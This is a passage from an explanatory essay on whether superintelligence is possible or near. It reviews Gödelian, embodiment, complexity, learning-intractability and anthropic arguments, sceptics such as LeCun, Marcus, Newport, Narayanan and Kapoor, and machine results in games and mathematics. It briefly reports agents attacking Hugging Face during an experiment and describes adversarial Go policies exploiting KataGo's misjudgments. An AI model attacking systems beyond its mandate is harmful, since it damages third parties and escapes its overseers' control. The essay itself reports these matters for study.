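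Gödel's theorem is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. It applies to any system that is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, that covers basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list. For any such system, Gödel showed how to write a sentence that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". Because the system is consistent, it cannot prove the sentence, so the sentence is true.

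Lucas imagines someone presenting him with a machine that is supposed to be equivalent to his mind. The mathematics the machine can prove corresponds to a formal system. Lucas constructs the Gödel sentence for that system and sees that it is true. The machine cannot prove it, so he is not that machine. He could do the same with any other machine, so he concludes that he is not a machine at all.

But Lucas can see only that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To know that the sentence is true, he has to know that the system is consistent. He might be confident of this for a short list of axioms, but hardly for a system that captured everything his own brain could ever prove, which would be too large and complicated for anyone to check. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection in 1960. Even experts can wrongly believe that a system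 is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years building a foundation for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. Turing had already remarked in a 1947 lecture that theorems of this kind do not limit how intelligent a machine can be if it is allowed to make mistakes.

Lucas and Penrose would have to prove that human mathematicians can reliably recognise truths that no program could, including a program that describes those mathematicians. Nobody has proved this. MIRI gives the standard reply to arguments from Gödel, asking why they don't rule out human intelligence too. Lucas answers that humans are not machines, but that is what he set out to show. Penrose thinks the brain is a physical object, so he has to suppose that some unknown physics is beyond computation. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff have suggested that the brain uses this physics through quantum effects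 in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. Few physicists or neuroscientists accept this.

Other theorems limit what programs can determine about programs. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued on similar grounds that no procedure could determine, for every possible AI, whether running it would harm people. Fox has since disputed that the theorem they relied on applies so broadly. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists many such results under headings such as undecidability, unlearnability and the unpredictability of superhuman AI.

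These results show that certain tests cannot work in every case, but not that the things being tested for cannot exist. Plenty of programs stop, and programmers can often prove that a particular one will. Similarly, some programs might be intelligent, and people might be able to tell, even if no test identifies every intelligent program. The results on unpredictability concern how well people could foresee the behaviour of a superhuman machine if one existed.

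### Bodies, skills and complex systems

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI in the 1960s, when researchers built programs from explicit facts and rules. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he drew on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty to argue that human skill doesn't work like that. An experienced driver changes gear without consulting rules. People who walk into a restaurant know at once what matters there because they have bodies, get hungry and grew up among others who eat. Dreyfus argued that writing this knowledge down as rules leads to an endless regress, since each rule needs further rules about when it applies.

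Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his time. Researchers spent decades trying to write out common sense by hand, with disappointing results. But today's leading systems learn from examples instead. Dreyfus took learning systems more seriously, though he doubted that one would generalise as people do unless it shared our bodies and needs. To turn this into an argument for impossibility, he would have to prove that nothing else, including text, video or years of experience in a robot, can substitute for a human body. He would also have to prove that better performance requires human-like understanding, which it plainly doesn't in chess. Having experienced needs such as hunger might help in negotiation or fiction, but that is only a reason to expect difficulty in those fields, not a proof that AI can't surpass people in them.

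Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a more ambitious argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They claim that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex dynamic system, the brain and the rest of the central nervous system, and that nobody can build a mathematical model of such a system that would run on a computer. Its parts and their interactions keep changing, it constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, and tiny differences grow into large ones, so physicists cannot write equations that predict it. Landgrebe and Smith argue that machine learning does no better, because it needs the future to resemble its training data, and a complex system can always do something new. Conversation is one of their main examples, because any remark can change what the conversation is about.

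Predicting a system is different from building another of the same kind. Weather models produce realistic storms, even though no forecaster can say where it will rain on a given afternoon six weeks from now. Similarly, nobody will ever predict exactly what a particular person will say next Tuesday, but an artificial mind would only have to say something at least as good.

Engineers might not need a model of the brain. They built aircraft without a mathematical model of a bird, and chess programs without one of Kasparov. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that aircraft designers had a theory of lift, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, but AI developers have made a great deal of progress without one. Their systems now hold long conversations on almost any subject, although Landgrebe and Smith had argued that machines would not master human language. They could call this imitation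 rather than mastery, but the definition of superintelligence concerns only performance. Landgrebe and Smith would have to prove that no program, however people arrive at it, can perform as well as a person in every area, and their argument shows at most that people won't arrive at one by modelling the brain.

Kelly makes a milder version of this argument. He accepts that a computer with unlimited time and memory could reproduce human thinking, but thinks in practice only something much like living tissue could do it at human speed. He does not see this as bad news for AI, because he expects machines to be most useful where they think differently from us.

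### A proof about learning from human behaviour

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes the most technical of the recent arguments. It accepts that the mind is a kind of computation but holds that machines cannot learn to be like us in any reasonable time. The paper quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too.

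They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning, and they make her task easier than it would be in reality. She has perfect data, with as many examples as she likes of situations and what people might do in them, and she can use any learning method that anyone ever invents. She must find a program, below a certain length, that picks a humanly possible behaviour slightly more often than chance. If people might do any of three things in some situation, out of a hundred possible behaviours, a random guess will be right 3% of the time. Her program has to beat the random score on average over situations, by a margin that may shrink as situations become more complicated, but not too quickly. Her method doesn't have to find such a program every time.

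Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this is intractable. Roughly, the time it takes grows so fast as situations become more complicated that no realistic amount of computing would be enough. Suppose, for example, that a task takes twice as many steps for each extra bit of information in the description of a situation. At 300 bits, which is less than a short text message, it would take more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

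The proof works by reduction, which means showing that a solution to one problem would also solve another that is known to be hard. The hard problem here is called Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive a supply of examples, each a string of zeros and ones labeled zero or one. You are promised that either some program below a certain length always gives the right label or no program below that length does noticeably better than a coin toss, and you must decide which is true.

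This problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast way to solve it would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems, including many in scheduling and route planning. Nobody has found a fast solution to any of these problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, although nobody has proved it.

Now suppose that Dr Ingenia has a learning method that works. She gives it the strings as if they were situations and the labels as if they were behaviours. If a perfect program exists, her method will sometimes find a program that does better than chance, and she can confirm this by trying it on new examples. If no such program exists, nothing her method produces will pass the test. By repeating this enough times, she could tell which case she was in, which would give her a fast solution to a problem that almost certainly has none. Her method therefore cannot exist. Van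 Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind.

The argument is weakest where it treats the strings as situations. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, observes that Dr Ingenia only needed a method that works on human behaviour, while the reduction requires one that works on any data whose examples a computer can generate quickly. Human behaviour is not arbitrary. Someone playing chess makes legal moves, and someone speaking English mostly produces English sentences. A method could use such patterns to learn how people behave and still fail on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance. If Dr Ingenia's problem does include all possible data, the theorem is correct, but it shows only that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer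 scientists have known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy tests the proof by applying it to image labelling. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to human behaviour, so one could replace that behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers use to train image recognition systems. The proof would then show that learning to label those photographs is intractable, but programs have done it well since 2012. It would even show that no program can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

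Van Rooij and colleagues wrongly infer that one problem is hard because it belongs to a family that is hard in general. Guerzhoy gives the example of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. This is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly, but it is easy when each clause has at most two terms. To prove their claim, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases, which would require a precise mathematical description of that behaviour. Their result also does not set a minimum for the real difficulty. They say it does because they gave Dr Ingenia such favourable conditions, but they also made her task harder by requiring her method to cope with every kind of data.

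One could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour includes the hard cases, since people with pencil and paper can carry out many kinds of procedures, including encrypting messages. Guerzhoy doubts this would work. Predicting someone's encrypted messages without their secret key is impossible, but no one would say that an AI falls short of human intelligence because it can't do so. And if people only carry out procedures they have already written down as code, a system could learn those procedures from the code.

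Language models already learn to predict the next word of human writing far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that such apparent successes cannot scale up to human cognition. That may be true, but their theorem does not prove it. Neither Guerzhoy nor anyone else has proved mathematically that learning human-like intelligence from data is easy.

### If superintelligence is common, why are we human?

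Pereira (2017) argues in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* that if the universe ever contained many superintelligent minds, they would do most of its thinking. We should then expect to be among them, and since we aren't, he concludes that they are probably rare or absent. His argument makes no claims about how minds or machines work.

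This is an example of anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions about the world from the fact that one is a particular kind of observer. Suppose that 95% of people carry one version of a gene and 5% carry another, and you don't know which version is the common one. A test shows that you have version A. You should then think it 95% likely that version A is the common one, because 95% of people who reason this way will be right. The underlying principle, which Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption, is that you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, which he calls your reference class.

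Pereira has to adjust the principle, because animals greatly outnumber people, and a random conscious creature would probably be an animal. He proposes weighting each mind by how much consciousness it has, in the same way that water is more typical of the Earth's surface than land even though there are more countries than oceans. Human minds may then be typical after all. The rest of the argument has three premises:

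1. If people create one superintelligence, many will follow.
2. If there are many, they will account for most of the consciousness that ever exists.
3. They probably do not account for most of it, because we would then be very untypical.

Pereira concludes that we will probably not create superintelligence. If the argument works, it can greatly change how likely you think superintelligence is. Suppose human minds make up a tenth of all consciousness if superintelligence never exists, and a millionth if it does. Finding that you are human is then 100,000 times more likely if superintelligence never exists. If you began by thinking the two outcomes equally likely, you should become almost certain that superintelligence will never exist. Even if you began 99.9% sure that it would arrive, you should end up giving it a chance of about 1%.

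Pereira assumes that superintelligent machines would be conscious. He is not convinced by the philosopher John Searle's argument that a digital computer never understands anything because it only manipulates symbols, and he adds that people might build conscious machines by copying biology. He thinks it unlikely that future computers will spend most of their power simulating minds like ours, which would make us typical again.

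The usual objection to this kind of reasoning is that the answer depends on the reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose one. Pereira chooses the widest possible class, all conscious observers across all space and time. One could instead choose observers who do not yet know whether anyone on their planet will build superintelligence. Everyone in that class lives before it arrives, if it ever does, so finding yourself there is no evidence about whether it will, and the factor of 100,000 disappears.

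Pereira says that the widest class makes sense when we are asking why we are ourselves and not some other conscious being. But we could ask other questions, and a superintelligence would never be unsure whether it was one of us. In the gene example, everyone agrees that the relevant class is people, whereas Pereira's conclusion depends almost entirely on which class we choose.

Some philosophers prefer a rival principle, the self-indication assumption, under which your existence is evidence that there are many observers. In the example, a universe with superintelligence contains 100,000 times as much consciousness, so this principle favours that universe by the same factor and the two effects cancel. The self-indication assumption has strange consequences of its own, such as making us confident that the universe is enormous before we have looked at it. Until philosophers settle which principle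 is right, Pereira's argument is a weak reason to change one's mind about superintelligence.

### What each argument would rule out

If Landgrebe and Smith were right, no digital computer could ever be superintelligent. That would leave only biological routes, such as enhancing human brains. Kelly's point about trade-offs would rule out any single machine that is better than people at virtually everything, but perhaps not a large collection of specialised machines.

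If Lucas and Penrose were right, the consequences for superintelligence would depend on how often people use the special insight they describe. If people need it only for unusual questions in mathematical logic, a computer without it could still be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, though not by Good's stricter one. But if ordinary thinking requires it, no conventional computer could be superintelligent by either definition. Even then, Penrose allows that people might one day build a device that uses the same physics as the brain.

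Each of the other arguments about how minds work would rule out only one route to superintelligence. Dreyfus's would rule it out for machines that follow handwritten rules, and perhaps for machines without bodies. If human behaviour turned out to be one of the hard cases, the theorem about Dr Ingenia would rule out learning to be human-like from examples of what people do. It would not apply to systems that learn by trial and error, as AlphaGo Zero did, or to a simulated brain. Chollet's argument would rule out a sudden leap by a machine cut off from the world, but not gradual progress by one that is part of it.

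Pereira's argument would make conscious superintelligence less likely by every route but would not rule any out. It would not apply to a superintelligence that was not conscious. It also does not identify what would stop people from building a conscious one, though Pereira mentions that we might destroy ourselves first.

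## The case that superintelligence is remote or would be less powerful than claimed

Many prominent sceptics accept that a machine could in principle outthink the best human minds. Some of them deny that anyone is close to building one, usually because they think large language models, the technology behind today's leading AI systems, cannot reach that level. Others expect AI to keep improving but think it will change the world slowly, and within limits that greater intelligence cannot remove. A person can hold either view without the other, and different evidence would count against each.

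### Language models and the physical world

Yann LeCun has long argued that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. He won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to found AMI Labs, which launched in January 2026.

In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that predicting the next word, as language models do, works well for programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). Most of what happens in the physical world is harder to predict. People can tell that a full glass falling off a table will break and wet the floor, but not where each splinter will land.

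Yann LeCun thinks language models can't plan. In an April lecture, he defined a "world model" as a system that predicts how an imagined action would change the current state of the world (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). A machine with a world model could predict the results of several actions and choose the action with the best result. He said that almost no current AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, which makes them a bad and possibly dangerous way to get things done.

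He proposes a design called JEPA, short for joint embedding predictive architecture. One part turns a video into a compact description that leaves out unpredictable detail. Another part predicts the next description, not the next picture. For the falling glass, it would predict "broken" and ignore the splinters. 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* reports that he told a computer vision conference in 2026 that predicting pixels is a false problem.

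LeCun also argues that a small child has seen about as much data as a large language model is trained on. CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi, “Bố già AI” tuyên bố* gives his figures. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, which comes to 115 terabytes. A large language model learns from 20 to 30 trillion tokens, each roughly a word and about three bytes, or 60 to 90 terabytes. A person would need several hundred thousand years to read that much. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

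Counting bytes is a crude measure of how much a learner can learn, because one moment of vision is almost the same as the next. Blind children receive no visual data and grow up just as intelligent. LeCun says touch replaces sight for them, but touch probably carries much less data. His conclusion also applies only to text, and companies already train systems on images and video and by trial and error.

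It is also unclear whether language models lack world models altogether. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model of the same type only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model formed an internal record of the board, and when the researchers altered that record, its predictions changed to match the new position. Othello is much simpler than the physical world, so the experiment shows only that learning to predict sequences can produce some model of what the sequences describe.

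LeCun did not change his view in 2026. In April he said that, at best, people might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* noted that the claim remained unverified, but Elon Musk took it as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026).

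LeCun pointed out that no car yet has level-5 autonomy, the ability to drive itself anywhere a person could, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that no robot comes close to doing what an eight-year-old can do without prior training. These examples are the closest he has come to proposing tests, and machines that passed them would remove his main evidence. Other users objected that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers. Those services don't yet cover everywhere people drive, so LeCun is right about level 5.

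LeCun's tests are better evidence that a machine is not yet superintelligent than that superintelligence is far off. A system that did research better than any scientist but could not load a dishwasher might soon work out how to build a machine that could. Someone who agreed with everything LeCun says about language models could still expect superintelligence within twenty years, through the world models he is trying to build.

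### Errors that add up

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, mainly objects that language models are unreliable. He argues that they reproduce patterns from their training data, so they fail unpredictably on cases that differ from it. He also argues that they invent facts because they have no explicit store of facts to check against. He wants to combine neural networks with older methods that use explicit rules and symbols. In September 2025, a month after OpenAI released GPT-5, he argued in *The New York Times* that making language models larger would not lead to superintelligence.

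Small error rates matter because long tasks have many steps. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the whole task, it will finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish 90% of the time. A system can therefore look impressive in a short demonstration and be useless for a month's work. By the same arithmetic, a seemingly small gain in reliability can suddenly make long tasks practical.

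Errors also stop adding up if something catches them. A programmer can run tests, and software can check a formal proof line by line. In May 2026, Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, Princeton computer scientists who are sceptical of superintelligence, examined the claim with three colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They point out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google did not release the code, but they still count the experiment as part of the mounting evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. This weakens Marcus's argument about work that is easy to check. The argument remains stronger for work such as legal strategy, where a mistake may go unnoticed for years.

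Marcus has been unusually willing to name tests. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a plain description, writing a Pulitzer-calibre book and making a Nobel-calibre discovery.

### Whether it is too early to discuss

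Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, thinks people are wrong to discuss superintelligence as if it were on its way. His *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* (2025) imagines a speaker at a bioethics conference who spends an hour on the best fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The other scientists would interrupt to ask why the speaker thought anyone would soon clone one. Newport says people who warn about superintelligence skip the equivalent question about their own subject. They spent years asking what would happen if someone built it, then changed the "if" to "when" after ChatGPT came out. When pressed, he writes, they fall back on the idea of an intelligence explosion. He calls this a sleight of hand because nobody knows how to build the machine that would start it.

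An older version of this argument compares worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes the usual answer that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but people are already devoting enormous resources to more capable AI. A reader of Newport's essay changed his analogy in the same way, arguing that a talk about fences would be sensible if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus and disagreed only about whether it would take five years or fifteen.

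That reader, a safety researcher, agrees with Newport that language models will not lead to superintelligence. But if one approach fails, researchers look for another, and twenty years is long enough to invent and develop several. Researchers have changed approach before, neglecting neural networks for decades and then adopting them almost everywhere. Another reader answered that experts have also been wrong about fusion power and self-driving cars, which is a fair reason to distrust confident dates, but not to be confident that superintelligence is more than twenty years away. Newport has a good argument against people who are sure that superintelligence is imminent, but not against the minister who gives it a one in ten chance.

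Newport's view of the technology has barely changed. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he writes that nobody knows how to create superintelligent machines or even whether they are possible, and that if they are, they are many key innovations away. But he has changed his view of the companies, and now wants someone to intervene against OpenAI and Anthropic because he thinks their belief in superintelligence makes them reckless. His main example is an experiment in summer 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

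Newport says he will start worrying about Tyrannosaurus paddocks when someone convinces him that cloning is close. More specifically, he says elsewhere in the first essay that nobody knows how to make current AI powerful enough to build whole new, cutting-edge computer systems on its own. An AI system that did this would answer his main objection.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make a different argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Their argument would hold even after a breakthrough in methods. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to have large effects. They think superintelligence as usually conceived is incoherent, but they accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely.

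Narayanan and Kapoor argue that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters, and that intelligence is only loosely connected to it. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another tool, so they compare it with people using AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI alone would be more intelligent than those people.

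They acknowledge that chess is a difficulty for this comparison. A person playing with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves. They expect few other real-world tasks to be like this, because most do not depend on extreme speed. If they are wrong, and research or military planning turns out to be like chess, people using AI for that work will in practice just do what it suggests.

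In their argument about timing, they divide the path from discovery to social change into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns these into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new laws, habits and ways of organising work. Each stage has its own speed limits, so faster invention does not remove the limits on later stages.

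Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. The large gains came only when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and reorganised the work. Safety concerns slow adoption further. Hospitals have good reason to be cautious about tools like one for detecting sepsis, which did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice, partly because it relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

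Early figures on AI fit this pattern. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it was used in at most 3.5% of working hours. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but has since withdrawn this. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and has hired 55% more radiologists since 2016. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan still expected AI to affect jobs slowly, and cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%.

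These figures describe systems that still needed a lot of human help. A machine that could learn a job as a new employee does might spread faster, because firms already know how to take on employees. It might also help redesign the workplace, which electric motors could not do in factories. But a regulator that takes two years to approve a drug would not decide sooner because the applicant was more intelligent.

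### What more intelligence would not help with

One limit that even a superintelligence would face comes from chaotic systems such as the weather, where small errors grow rapidly. Suppose that errors double every two days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would then let you forecast about 20 days further ahead, and gaining another 20 days would take another thousandfold improvement. Better measurements help less in the real atmosphere because the smallest errors grow fastest, and meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at around two weeks.

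Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar claim about human affairs. They think much of the error in forecasting events such as elections is "irreducible" because events are partly random, and that trained people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. If these predictions clearly failed, that would count against their view that human performance in such fields is near the limit.

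Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, replied with a version of Chalmers's argument from evolution, saying that early humans did not need to be accurate forecasters. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they mean modern people with training, data and tools. They say that a huge amount of computation adds little in forecasting, unlike in chess. Forecasting competitions can test this claim, which neither side can settle by argument.

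A system that cannot be predicted may still be controllable. A pilot cannot predict each gust of wind but keeps the aircraft level by repeatedly correcting its course. A machine that noticed changes sooner and responded better than its rivals could gain a great deal without predicting far ahead. Mathematics, software and chip design are also not chaotic in this way. Chaos would therefore limit a superintelligence's ability to forecast more than its ability to engineer.

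The need for experiments is another limit, because thinking faster does not speed up cells or clinical trials. Narayanan and Kapoor add that society restricts experiments on people, and they doubt that it will, or should, let AI developers rapidly expand such experiments. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours of self-play, but self-driving cars took over two decades to improve through a similar cycle of practice and correction, because a mistake on the road can kill someone.

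Sometimes a machine can predict a result without an experiment. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein shapes that might otherwise have taken months of laboratory work to determine. But it learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out over decades. Where no such record exists, as with the effects of an untried economic policy, someone has to run the experiment and wait for the results.

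### Inside the laboratory

The four stages describe how AI spreads from its makers to everyone else, so they are little help in judging what a system can do while it is still in the laboratory. A company that builds a better AI researcher can use it the same day, because it has no customers to persuade and its staff already know how to use the system. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company already delegates a growing share of AI development to its own systems, which speeds up the work. As of August 2026, people still had to choose the research goals and check the results, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

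Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds even if progress in methods becomes arbitrarily fast. Taken literally, this means a company could build a machine next year that meets Bostrom's definition without contradicting their argument. The argument would then be about how soon such a machine would affect the economy, not about whether one is near.

AI can also have some effects before organisations adopt it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an experiment, and no customer had to buy them first. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves noted in May 2026 that an attacker can cause harm without the slow process of organisational adoption. For such misuse, they rely on a separate argument that society can strengthen its defences.

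They also deny that AI could reach superintelligence by improving itself in a laboratory, because a better technical design does not remove the external bottlenecks to building and deploying the next system. A company does need more chips, electricity and sometimes data from the outside world. These needs would slow self-improvement, but whether they would stop it depends on how far better ideas can make up for scarce chips and data.

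Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis, since it is about impact. That makes it hard to test against AI's scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI can do. But according to the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. In a footnote to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement.

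## How far above human performance machines have gone

Much of the disagreement about superintelligence is about headroom, the distance between the best human performance on a task and the best attainable. Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people are already close to the limit at forecasting political events. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the limit. Nobody can measure headroom directly, because that would require a perfect performer to compare people with. But when a machine beats the best people at a task by some margin, the headroom must be at least that large.

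### Games

The clearest measurements come from board games. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (David Silver and colleagues, 2018) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that was given the rules of each game but no human games to learn from. It played against itself, and the results were used to train its neural network to better predict who would win and which moves were worth examining. Its chess training took about 44 million games over nine hours, and it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours. In a match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Stockfish was already far stronger than any human player, so the result showed that even play far above the human level could be improved.

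DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of his generation, by four games to one in 2016. AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from self-play, later reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee. In the Elo system, a player who leads by D rating points should score 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the available points, so with a lead of 1,446, AlphaGo Zero should lose to the earlier version about once in 4,100 games.

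The gap between machines and people looks smaller when measured by handicap. In January 2018 the Chinese Go program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, a two-stone head start and won. Members of the same Go club often play each other with a handicap that size. A small advantage on each move adds up over a long game, so a machine may not need to think vastly better than people to beat them nearly every time.

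A superhuman player can also have weaknesses that a person can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. Their program was bad at Go in general but won by steering KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudged. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. Top professionals would still lose to KataGo if they played normally.

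Machines have indisputably surpassed people at games such as chess and Go, but games suit machines unusually well. The rules are complete, so a computer can simulate the game perfectly. The winner is never in dispute, and a computer can easily play another million games. AlphaZero also needed a separately trained network for each game, so the network that played Go could not play chess. Its record shows that people can be far from the best possible play even in games they have studied for centuries, but not whether a more general system could surpass people by as much in subjects where rules and results are less clear.

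### Mathematics

Mathematics now provides the strongest evidence that AI can exceed human performance. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, assembled FrontierMath Tier 4 from problems that could take specialists weeks to solve and whose answers a program can check. The test had 50 problems when it launched in July 2025, and the best AI system solved about 5% of them. In June 2026 Epoch published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a corrected set of 43 problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then solved all but one, and soon afterwards solved the last, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the test saturated.

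No human has a score on Tier 4 to compare with this, partly because the problems span too many specialities for one mathematician to attempt them all. For *Is AI already superhuman on FrontierMath?* (2025), Epoch gave easier problems from the same benchmark to eight teams of mathematicians and strong students. The average team solved 19% in four and a half hours. The teams would have done better with more time, so the comparison favours machines, but no one expects a small team to solve all of Tier 4, however long it had.

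Open problems are a harder test than benchmark problems, whose authors already know the answers. But a problem listed as open may already have a published solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, explained that the model had found solutions in existing papers. He had marked the problems as open because he did not know of those papers.

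In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The problem is to place a given number of points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the number of such pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points, but the model found arrangements with more. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers, who said the model had used some far from trivial human mathematics but thought no human should get credit for the solution.

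The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down is one of seven "Millennium Prize" problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling each. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that such a flow can break down. In the flow that OpenAI's system constructed, a vortex shrinks and spins faster until its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The project, mentioned earlier, ran about 10,000 agents at once. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, they reached a solution after 88 hours, and turning it into a form that a computer could check took another 17.

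The result settles two of the four statements that the Clay Institute would accept as a solution, both of which allow a smooth external force to act on the fluid. The agents also had human ideas to build on. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been using AI to work on related problems, extending a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa pioneered. Buckmaster said that OpenAI had followed the same route, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). OpenAI denies any wrongdoing. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result. At that point mathematicians thought OpenAI's proof looked correct but had not fully vetted it, as HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* reports.

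On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds more manuscripts from an unreleased model. The Next Web counted 722, and other outlets gave 706 or 719. Many include proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, so the whole release should not be counted as several hundred established theorems. Even a few dozen correct solutions to problems that specialists cared about would be far more than any mathematician produces in a year.

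### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann posed a hypothesis about the inputs at which the zeta function equals zero, which determine how the prime numbers are spread out. The function is zero at every negative even number. Riemann's hypothesis is that all its other zeros are complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. If this is true, a standard estimate of how many primes there are below a given number is never wrong by much more than the square root of that number. For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million and the estimate is about 78,627, so the error is about 129, compared with a square root of 1,000 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*).

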